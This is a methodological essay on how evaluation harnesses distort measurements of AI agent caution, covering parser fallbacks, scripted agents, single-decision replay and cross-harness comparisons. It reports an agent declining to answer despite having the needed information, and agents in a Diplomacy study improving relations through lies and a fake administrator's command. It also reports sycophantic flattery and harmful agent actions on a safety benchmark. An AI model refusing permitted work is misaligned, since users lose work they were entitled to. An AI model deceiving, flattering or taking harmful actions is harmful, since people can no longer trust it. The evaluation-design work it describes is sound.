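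Their parser also treats some wrong answers as invalid. According to the paper, a sorted list is valid only if it contains the right numbers in the right order, and a division result only if it is close to the true value. Wrong answers could therefore be classed as parse failures and left out of the accuracy figure. It isn't clear whether this happened, because the paper says unreadable responses were left out, but its pseudocode counts every response in the total. A trading test would have the same flaw if its parser accepted only legal orders. Illegal trades would be dropped as parse failures while holds were still counted, so the model would look more passive than it was.

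Excluding a failed turn is reasonable when the failure had nothing to do with what the model wrote, for example when the server was down before it received the request. Even then, a rule that removes every turn for one model leaves that model untested. Exclusion is also reasonable when the conclusion is the same at both the lower and upper bounds. In either case, the report should include the number of excluded turns for each model and condition.

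### Log inspection at scale

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and published the logs. Its researchers inspected 2,184 of the transcripts, from four benchmarks, using a tool called Docent. Docent has a language model read each transcript and flag it if it matches a written description. The researchers began with simple questions, such as whether the agent had broken an instruction, and refined each one into a set of explicit rules, which GPT-5 then applied.

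For three of the benchmarks, with 1,634 transcripts, they report how often the reader flagged environmental barriers and tool failures. An environmental barrier is an obstacle outside the agent's control, such as a crashed browser or a missing software package. A tool failure is an error in the agent's use of its tools, such as a call that fails repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Barrier, failed runs | Barrier, successful runs | Tool failure, failed runs | Tool failure, successful runs |
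|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 56.4% | 2.3% | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.8% | 28.0% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published research) | 40.3% | 10.6% | 89.7% | 83.9% |

The barriers matter most for measures of passivity. An agent whose browser crashes stops without an answer, and a scorer that counts early stops would record this as passivity. Reading only failed runs can also mislead. Nearly every failed SciCode run contained a tool error, but so did every successful run, so the presence of a tool error does not explain the failures.

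The 56.4 percent figure for AssistantBench may include some runs in which the agent gave up, because the rule identified barriers by elimination. It flagged a run that ended without a final answer if neither repeated failed clicks nor the 20-step limit explained the ending.

People checked some of the flags and agreed with 87 percent of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94 percent of 36 similar flags on tau-bench, and all 31 flags on CORE-Bench for agents that verified their work. The researchers report no such check for the barrier flags. They also measured only how many flags were right, not how many problems went unflagged, because confirming that a long transcript contains no problem takes much more work. The true rates could therefore be higher than the reported ones. An evaluator can roughly estimate how many problems were missed by having people read a random sample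 of the unflagged transcripts.

The inspection also revealed caution that the benchmark had induced. AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found the information they needed but declined to answer because they weren't sure it was sufficient. The scores could not have shown this, because an agent that abstains gets zero, as does one that leaks a user's credit card number.

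The researchers discovered that an agent supplied with tau-bench had examples from the test itself in its prompt. They discarded the results of those runs, which had already cost about $1,000.

Even when a flag is accurate, the fault may not have caused the failure. An agent whose browser crashed might have given up two steps later anyway. The researchers note that to find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error and continue from there, which was beyond their computing budget.

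## Changing the harness and running the test again

Stored outputs can show that a harness lost an order, but not how the model would have behaved without the fault. To find out, an evaluator has to change one part of the harness, keep everything else the same and run the test again. When Qu and Chen repaired their trading harness, the artificial holds disappeared, but several changes took effect on the same day, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

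### Scripted agents

The simplest experiments replace the language model with a scripted agent, a short program that returns text the evaluator wrote in advance. The evaluator already knows what each output means, so any mismatch between the output and what the harness records is a fault in the harness.

| Scripted agent | What the record should show | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a legal trade on every turn | A trade and a changed position on every turn | Lost orders; an environment that ignores them |
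| Writes "hold" on every turn | A chosen hold on every turn, and no credit on tasks that needed a trade | A parser that finds orders in plain text; a scorer that rewards inaction |
| Returns an empty reply | A missing output on every turn, and no credit for refusing | A fallback that the log presents as the model's choice |
| Declines every request in words | A refusal on every turn | Refusals counted as errors or holds |
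| Writes each legal action in several formats | The same action in every format | A parser that is too strict |

The agent that always trades never chooses to hold, so any holds in its log come from the harness. If the log shows holds on 4 percent of its turns, the harness adds at least that much apparent conservatism, even when every order is perfectly formatted. The agent that always sends an empty reply checks the opposite extreme. The same test showed that an agent could pass 38 percent of tau-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing.

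To test formats, suppose the legal actions are buy, sell, hold and cancel. The evaluator writes each action in six formats: as a bare line, in bold, in lower case, as JSON, inside a code block and after a paragraph of reasoning. The parser can process the resulting 24 outputs in under a second. The test should also include a few traps, such as "I considered selling, but I will hold", from which the parser must extract "hold". The best source of further formats is the models' own failed outputs.

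Even a simple parser can fail such a test. The harness in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) read multiple-choice answers by converting the output to capitals and searching for a standalone letter from A to D. If the code takes the first match, it would read "A likely answer is C" as option A. The harness also stopped each model after eight tokens, so a reply beginning "Based on the passage, the best answer is" would end before it reached the letter. The paper states both rules, and most of its prompts pushed models towards a bare letter or digit. But a scripted agent would have shown in advance how the harness handles answers written as full sentences.

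Scripted agents only test the formats and situations the evaluator thought of. A harness that passes can still lose orders from a real model.

### Swapping the fallback

The next experiment changes what the harness does when it can't read an output. In the example of 1,000 trading turns, the log contained 280 holds. The model chose 100 of them, and the harness substituted the other 180. Suppose the evaluator replaces the passive fallback with a random choice among four legal actions, one of which is hold. About a quarter of the 180 failed turns, or 45, will become holds. The expected total falls from 280 to 145, although the model's outputs are the same.

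An evaluator who doesn't know how often the harness used its fallback can work it out from the drop. Let H₁ be the number of holds with the passive fallback, H₂ the number with the random one, and k the number of legal actions. The number of fallbacks is

F = k(H₁ − H₂) / (k − 1)

Here F is 4 × 135 / 3, or 180, which leaves 100 holds that the model chose. Because the substitutes are random, H₂ will usually fall between 134 and 156, and the estimate of F will vary by about 15 in either direction. A log that marks each fallback makes the calculation unnecessary, but the swap is still useful for checking the marks. An outsider who can set the fallback but can't see the code can also use it.

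The swap shows whether the model or the harness chose the action on those 180 turns, but someone still has to read the outputs to find out what the model was trying to do.

The arithmetic also assumes that turns don't affect each other, but in a continuous test they do. A random "buy" spends cash, so on the next turn the model may hold because it has no money left, or sell to undo a purchase it never ordered. The number of holds it chooses will no longer be 100, so H₁ − H₂ will combine the effect of the fallback with the effect of a different portfolio.

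A passive fallback can also change the model's later behaviour. Barton and colleagues found that a run of recorded decisions to observe could lead their trading agents to observe again. If a harness records unreadable orders as holds and then lists them in the prompt as the model's recent decisions, the model may start to hold by choice. Correcting the old log won't remove this induced caution.

### Replaying one decision

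Replaying decisions from a fixed state avoids this problem. The evaluator saves the environment, the prompt and the agent's memory at a chosen turn, then restores them for each run. The model makes one decision, and the evaluator discards whatever follows. Every version of the harness then starts from the same state, and no substituted action can affect a later decision.

Duffy and colleagues built this into their Diplomacy harness and call it Critical State Analysis. They replay one phase of a game between 30 and 120 times under each experimental condition. This uses about one eightieth of the tokens needed to play the same number of full matches to the game year 1930, and an experiment with 120 replays cost them less than $10.

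They used it for prompt design and for a study of persuasion. For that study, they set up a position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and for a given model they varied only the instructions on how to win those powers over. A fake administrator's command improved relations in 31 percent of attempts, and lies did so in 11 percent. In full games, accumulated differences in alliances and armies could easily have hidden such a gap.

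The same method would suit hold rates, but replaying one position many times can give a false sense of precision. If a model holds in about 28 percent of replays, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 120 replays and about 16 with 30. Those margins apply only to that position. A model might hold every time when its army is defending a threatened centre and never when a neighbouring centre is undefended, so an evaluator interested in general caution learns more from running 120 positions once each than from running one position 120 times. The evaluator should draw the positions at random from recorded games, because moments hand-picked as "critical" are likely to be ones where acting seems urgent. Replays also add little if the evaluator has turned off random variation in the model's wording, since the model will mostly repeat itself.

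Replay removes gradual effects along with unwanted ones, so it would not show an agent growing more passive over 50 turns as its own holds accumulate in memory. To study that, the evaluator has to run whole episodes and count each one as a single result.

### Twelve models in 26 harnesses

Changing the harness for one model shows how that model responds. Comparing models requires running every model in every version of the harness, as Parupudi did with multiple-choice questions. Twelve open-weight models from four families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered the same 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA under 26 configurations. In 24 of these, which combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, the model wrote an answer. The other two asked for no written answer and took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

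Parupudi chose configurations that evaluators actually use and designed none to trip a model up, yet gemma4-31b's scores ranged from 31 to 89 percent. With lettered options in their original order, it scored 88 percent. When digits replaced the letters and the wording changed slightly, two other models beat it, the second with 60 percent, so its own score was no higher than that. Its lowest scores probably came from the probability method, under which it ranked ninth and tenth.

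To compare the three kinds of change, Parupudi varied one at a time, kept the other two at a reference setting, and counted the questions that a model answered correctly under every variant.

| What varied | Variants | Questions correct under every variant (average of 12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 6 | 60% |
| Prompt format | 4 | 40% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31% |
| All of these | 26 | 11% |

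The scoring method had the largest effect on average and for nine of the twelve models, even though it had the fewest variants and so the fewest chances to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. But changing the scoring method also changed the prompt. The two probability configurations show the model the question without the list of options, so the model can't compare them before answering. This may account for some of the effect that Parupudi attributes to scoring.

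Rankings changed too, with four different models coming first in at least one configuration. One of them, mixtral-8x7b, was eleventh under the reference settings and won only one configuration, by a negligible margin of three questions. There is stronger evidence for the switch between gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b. In the two formats that share a question stem, across all six orders of the options, gemma4-31b won with letters and qwen3-14b won with digits, always by at least 91 questions.

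These results don't measure caution, because the models only had to choose one of four options and Parupudi's parser scored any output without a recognizable answer as wrong. It would have given the same mark to a model that declined to answer, one that explained itself past the eight-token limit and one that chose the wrong option. Parupudi suggests separating wrong answers from unreadable ones in future work, and the released data include a count of the unreadable ones for each question. Until someone separates them, the grid shows that a harness can enormously change a model's apparent ability, but not how often it makes a willing model look unwilling. Parupudi doesn't claim that effects of this size would appear in leading proprietary models.

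One of the study's recommendations would be a mistake in a test of caution. Parupudi advises comparing two models only on questions where each model's result, right or wrong, is the same in all 26 configurations. For neighbouring models in the ranking, that left between 72 and 336 of the 3,679 questions. The equivalent for caution would be to keep only the turns on which each model always holds or always acts. That would remove the borderline decisions, where two models are most likely to differ in caution.

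### One harness for every agent

Agents are harder to test this way because each benchmark usually comes with its own harness. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven agent benchmarks into one shared harness, kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria, and compared the results with the scores from the original harnesses.

Scores moved in both directions in the shared harness. On a test of working with databases, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7 to 63.3 percent. Judging from the logs, most of that gain seems to have come from replacing a text format for actions, which had caused parse failures, with structured tool calls. On tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o fell from 61.2 to 28.7 percent while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0 to 55.7 percent, reversing their order. These are old models, and the original scores came from earlier runs, so changes in the models behind the same names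 may have contributed to the differences.

A few of the results directly concern conservatism. BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, has one set of prompts for which the model should call a tool and another for which no available tool is suitable.

| Model | Harness | Called a tool when one was suitable | Made no call when none was suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | 81.3% | 79.9% |
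| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Shared | 37.5% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original | 75.0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shared | 81.3% | 77.7% |

In the original harness, Qwen looked slightly readier than Gemini to use a suitable tool. In the shared harness, it looked less than half as ready as Gemini. Every percentage for the suitable-tool prompts is a multiple of one sixteenth, so that set probably contains only 16 prompts, and the exact size of the change is uncertain. The results for prompts without a suitable tool show that Qwen did not stop making calls across the board. On those prompts, Gemini became less restrained, even though the correct response was not to call a tool.

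The shared harness also made models look less safe. On Agent-SafetyBench, the share of interactions scored as safe fell from 31.2 to 21.0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 37.3 to 22.9 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Zhu and colleagues read some of the logs and suggest that the shared harness let more actions go through, including harmful ones that the original harness had failed to parse or complete. If they are right, roughly a third of these models' apparent safety came from failed actions. The different prompt may also have changed what the models tried to do, and separating the two explanations would require counts of attempted actions.

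One BFCL question illustrates how a harness can make a model abstain. The model had to identify the coach of the team with the most Olympic titles in women's football, find the school that coach attended, and name its headmistress as of April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the live web with the same tools in both harnesses, and its first three searches were identical. In BFCL's harness it then answered "I do not know" with 17 of its 20 steps unused, even though it already had a page identifying the coach, Emma Hayes. In the shared harness it searched for her school and reached the right answer, Sarah Creasey.

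BFCL's prompt gives the model the exact words "I do not know" to use when it doesn't know the answer, and contains no example of a multi-stage search. The shared harness includes a worked example of such a search, periodic prompts to list the facts still missing, and encouragement to try another approach after an error. Any of these could have kept Gemini searching. Each harness gave the same result in two runs with slightly different search output, but the comparison covers only one question, and the harnesses differ in too many ways to say which feature mattered.

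### Is one fixed harness enough?

Zhu and colleagues defend using one harness for all models in their earlier position paper, and compare it to a wind tunnel. A wind tunnel doesn't reproduce real flight, but it holds the air's speed, density and temperature constant so that engineers can attribute a difference in lift to the wing. On this view, a fixed harness lets evaluators attribute a difference in scores to the model.

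Using the same harness for every model removes one obvious source of error, but it can't make the harness equally suitable for each model. In the shared harness of *UniACE*, parse failures made up 37.8 percent of the causes of failure assigned to DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16.9 percent of those assigned to Gemini-3-Flash. Running out of steps accounted for 32.4 percent of the causes assigned to GPT-5-mini. A count of passive turns in that harness would therefore include different amounts of artefact for each model. Parupudi's results show a similar problem. A test with lettered options and a test with digits each treated gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b identically, but the two tests had different winners.

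Running models in a single harness shows which one does better, or holds back more, in that harness. An evaluator needs results from at least two harnesses to draw any broader conclusion.

### The same model through an API and a chatbot

Most evaluators test a model through its API, the interface for software, while most people use a chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts both ways to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks and ran every prompt five times. They opened a new browser session for each prompt, with personalization turned off, and submitted the API and chatbot requests within seconds of each other.

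Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The systems' rankings were only partly preserved, with an average correlation of 0.52 between the two orders (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The order barely changed where the systems' scores were far apart, but the correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all of them scored between about 92 and 96 percent.

Unreadable answers can't explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues extracted answers from both sources with the same method, which succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. A human check of 1,280 items, mostly ones marked wrong or unreadable, matched the automatic result on 98.7 percent of them.

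The largest gap appeared on a behavioural benchmark that pairs a personal dispute with a version in which the moral roles are reversed, and measures how often a model sides with the writer in both. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding this kind of flattery was 28.4 points higher through the API than in the chatbot. Wang and colleagues did not measure refusals or passive choices, but if flattery can differ this much between an API and a chatbot, an evaluator shouldn't assume that caution is the same in both.

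They also tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Adding system prompts for these products, published by other people, brought the consistency of repeated answers close to the chatbots' level, but the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (This figure is larger than 3.4 because it ignores the direction of each gap, and it covers only five systems.) Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The published system prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't confirm that the chatbot and the API run exactly the same version of a model. Because the cause of the gap is unknown, an evaluator who wants to describe a chatbot's caution has to test the chatbot itself.

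### Testing whether model A is more cautious than model B

Suppose a trading test records that model A holds on 28 percent of turns and model B on 10 percent. The gap could come from the parser, the prompt or the models. A small experiment with both models, two prompts and two parsers can separate these possibilities.

The first prompt is the original. The second should differ only in the suspected feature, such as a definition of "hold" that mentions uncertainty. The strict parser is the original, with its passive fallback, and the tolerant parser is the one the evaluator has already tested against human readings. Both parsers read the same outputs, so the experiment needs four sets of model runs instead of eight. Each run is a single decision from a saved state.

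The table shows hold rates in percent for A and B, in that order, under idealized results.

| Original prompt, strict parser | Original prompt, tolerant parser | New prompt, strict parser | New prompt, tolerant parser | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 28 / 10 | 10 / 10 | Recording artefact: the strict parser lost A's orders under both prompts |
| 28 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | Recording artefact that occurs only with the original prompt |
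| 28 / 10 | 28 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | Induced caution: the original prompt made A hold |
| 28 / 10 | 19 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | Half of A's excess is an artefact and half is induced |
| 28 / 10 | 28 / 10 | 10 / 28 | 10 / 28 | The prompt decides which model is more cautious |
| 28 / 10 | 28 / 10 | 28 / 10 | 28 / 10 | A's greater caution is stable over the conditions tested |

An artefact that occurs only with the original prompt can be mistaken for caution caused by that prompt. When the prompt changes, A tries to trade just as often as before but writes orders the strict parser can read, so its measured hold rate falls from 28 to 10 percent. With that parser alone, the result looks the same as if the original prompt had made A cautious. Duffy and colleagues' prompts may have had some of this effect, since they made orders more accurate as well as bolder. Changing the prompt and the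 parser separately, and then together, shows whether the original prompt made the model cautious or only led it to write orders the parser couldn't read.

Stable results support only the claim that A holds more than B in this kind of trading, under these prompts. A third prompt might still reverse the order, and A may hold because it can't work out when a trade is worthwhile. Someone also has to judge whether the extra holds were mistakes.

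### How many decisions the test needs

Real results are never as tidy as the table, so the evaluator needs enough decisions to distinguish a difference from chance. The usual formula for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of decisions for each model under each prompt. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which means that two models with the same hold rate would appear to differ 5 percent of the time. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 28 and 10 percent,

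n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.09) / 0.0324 = 70.6

or 71 decisions. Smaller differences need far more. Telling 28 percent from 20 takes about 440 decisions per model, and telling 12 percent from 10 takes about 3,800.

Showing that a prompt affects A differently from B also takes more decisions, because all four rates are uncertain. If A drops from 28 to 10 percent under the new prompt while B stays at 10, the evaluator needs about 115 decisions for each model under each prompt.

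These figures assume independent decisions, but turns in the same episode are not independent. A model that has just bought a share has a reason to keep it on the next turn, and one that misread the rules at the start may hold until the end. Twenty turns from one episode therefore contain much less information than twenty decisions from separate episodes.

A standard correction multiplies the number of decisions by

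1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of turns per episode and ρ measures how alike the turns within an episode are, from 0 for independent turns to 1 for identical ones. With 20 turns per episode and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The evaluator then needs 341 turns, or 18 episodes, for each model. Seventy-one turns from only four episodes would be worth about 15 independent decisions. If ρ is 1, so that a model either holds throughout an episode or never holds, the evaluator needs 71 whole episodes.

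ρ has to come from a pilot run. Saved states from separate episodes largely avoid the problem if the model makes one decision from each. If it makes several from the same state, the analysis should keep them together. Wang and colleagues had five runs of every question, and they resampled questions, not individual runs, to estimate the uncertainty in how consistent the answers were.

Wang and colleagues also made 63 comparisons of accuracy between systems and benchmarks. Even with no real differences, about three of these would have been significant at the 5 percent level by chance, so they applied a correction for multiple tests. An evaluator who compares many models under many prompts needs such a correction too.

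### Changing the harness until the model looks bold

The same experiments can mislead when the evaluator already has an answer in mind. Someone convinced that a model is bold may keep loosening the parser and rewording the prompt until the hold rate falls to what they expected. Each change may be defensible, but the final rate reflects the evaluator's decision to stop there.

Chance alone can produce what looks like a large improvement. Suppose a model has a 28 percent chance of holding on each decision, whichever of ten prompts it receives, and the evaluator tests each prompt on 71 decisions. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 20 percent. If the evaluator reports only that result, the prompt will appear to have reduced the model's caution by more than a quarter.

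The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the prompts, parsers, exclusion rules and number of decisions before seeing how the models compare. The evaluator should make any adjustments on a separate set of tasks and use new tasks for the final comparison. A fix for one model has to apply to all of them, and the report should give the results for every version of the harness, including those that made the model look timid.

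Repairs can also go too far. If each revision makes the parser more tolerant, it will eventually find orders in outputs that contain none. A prompt that strongly discourages holding will produce trades that a sensible player would not make. Rerunning the scripted agents after every change helps catch the parser error. The agent that writes "hold" on every turn should still have a recorded hold rate of 100 percent.
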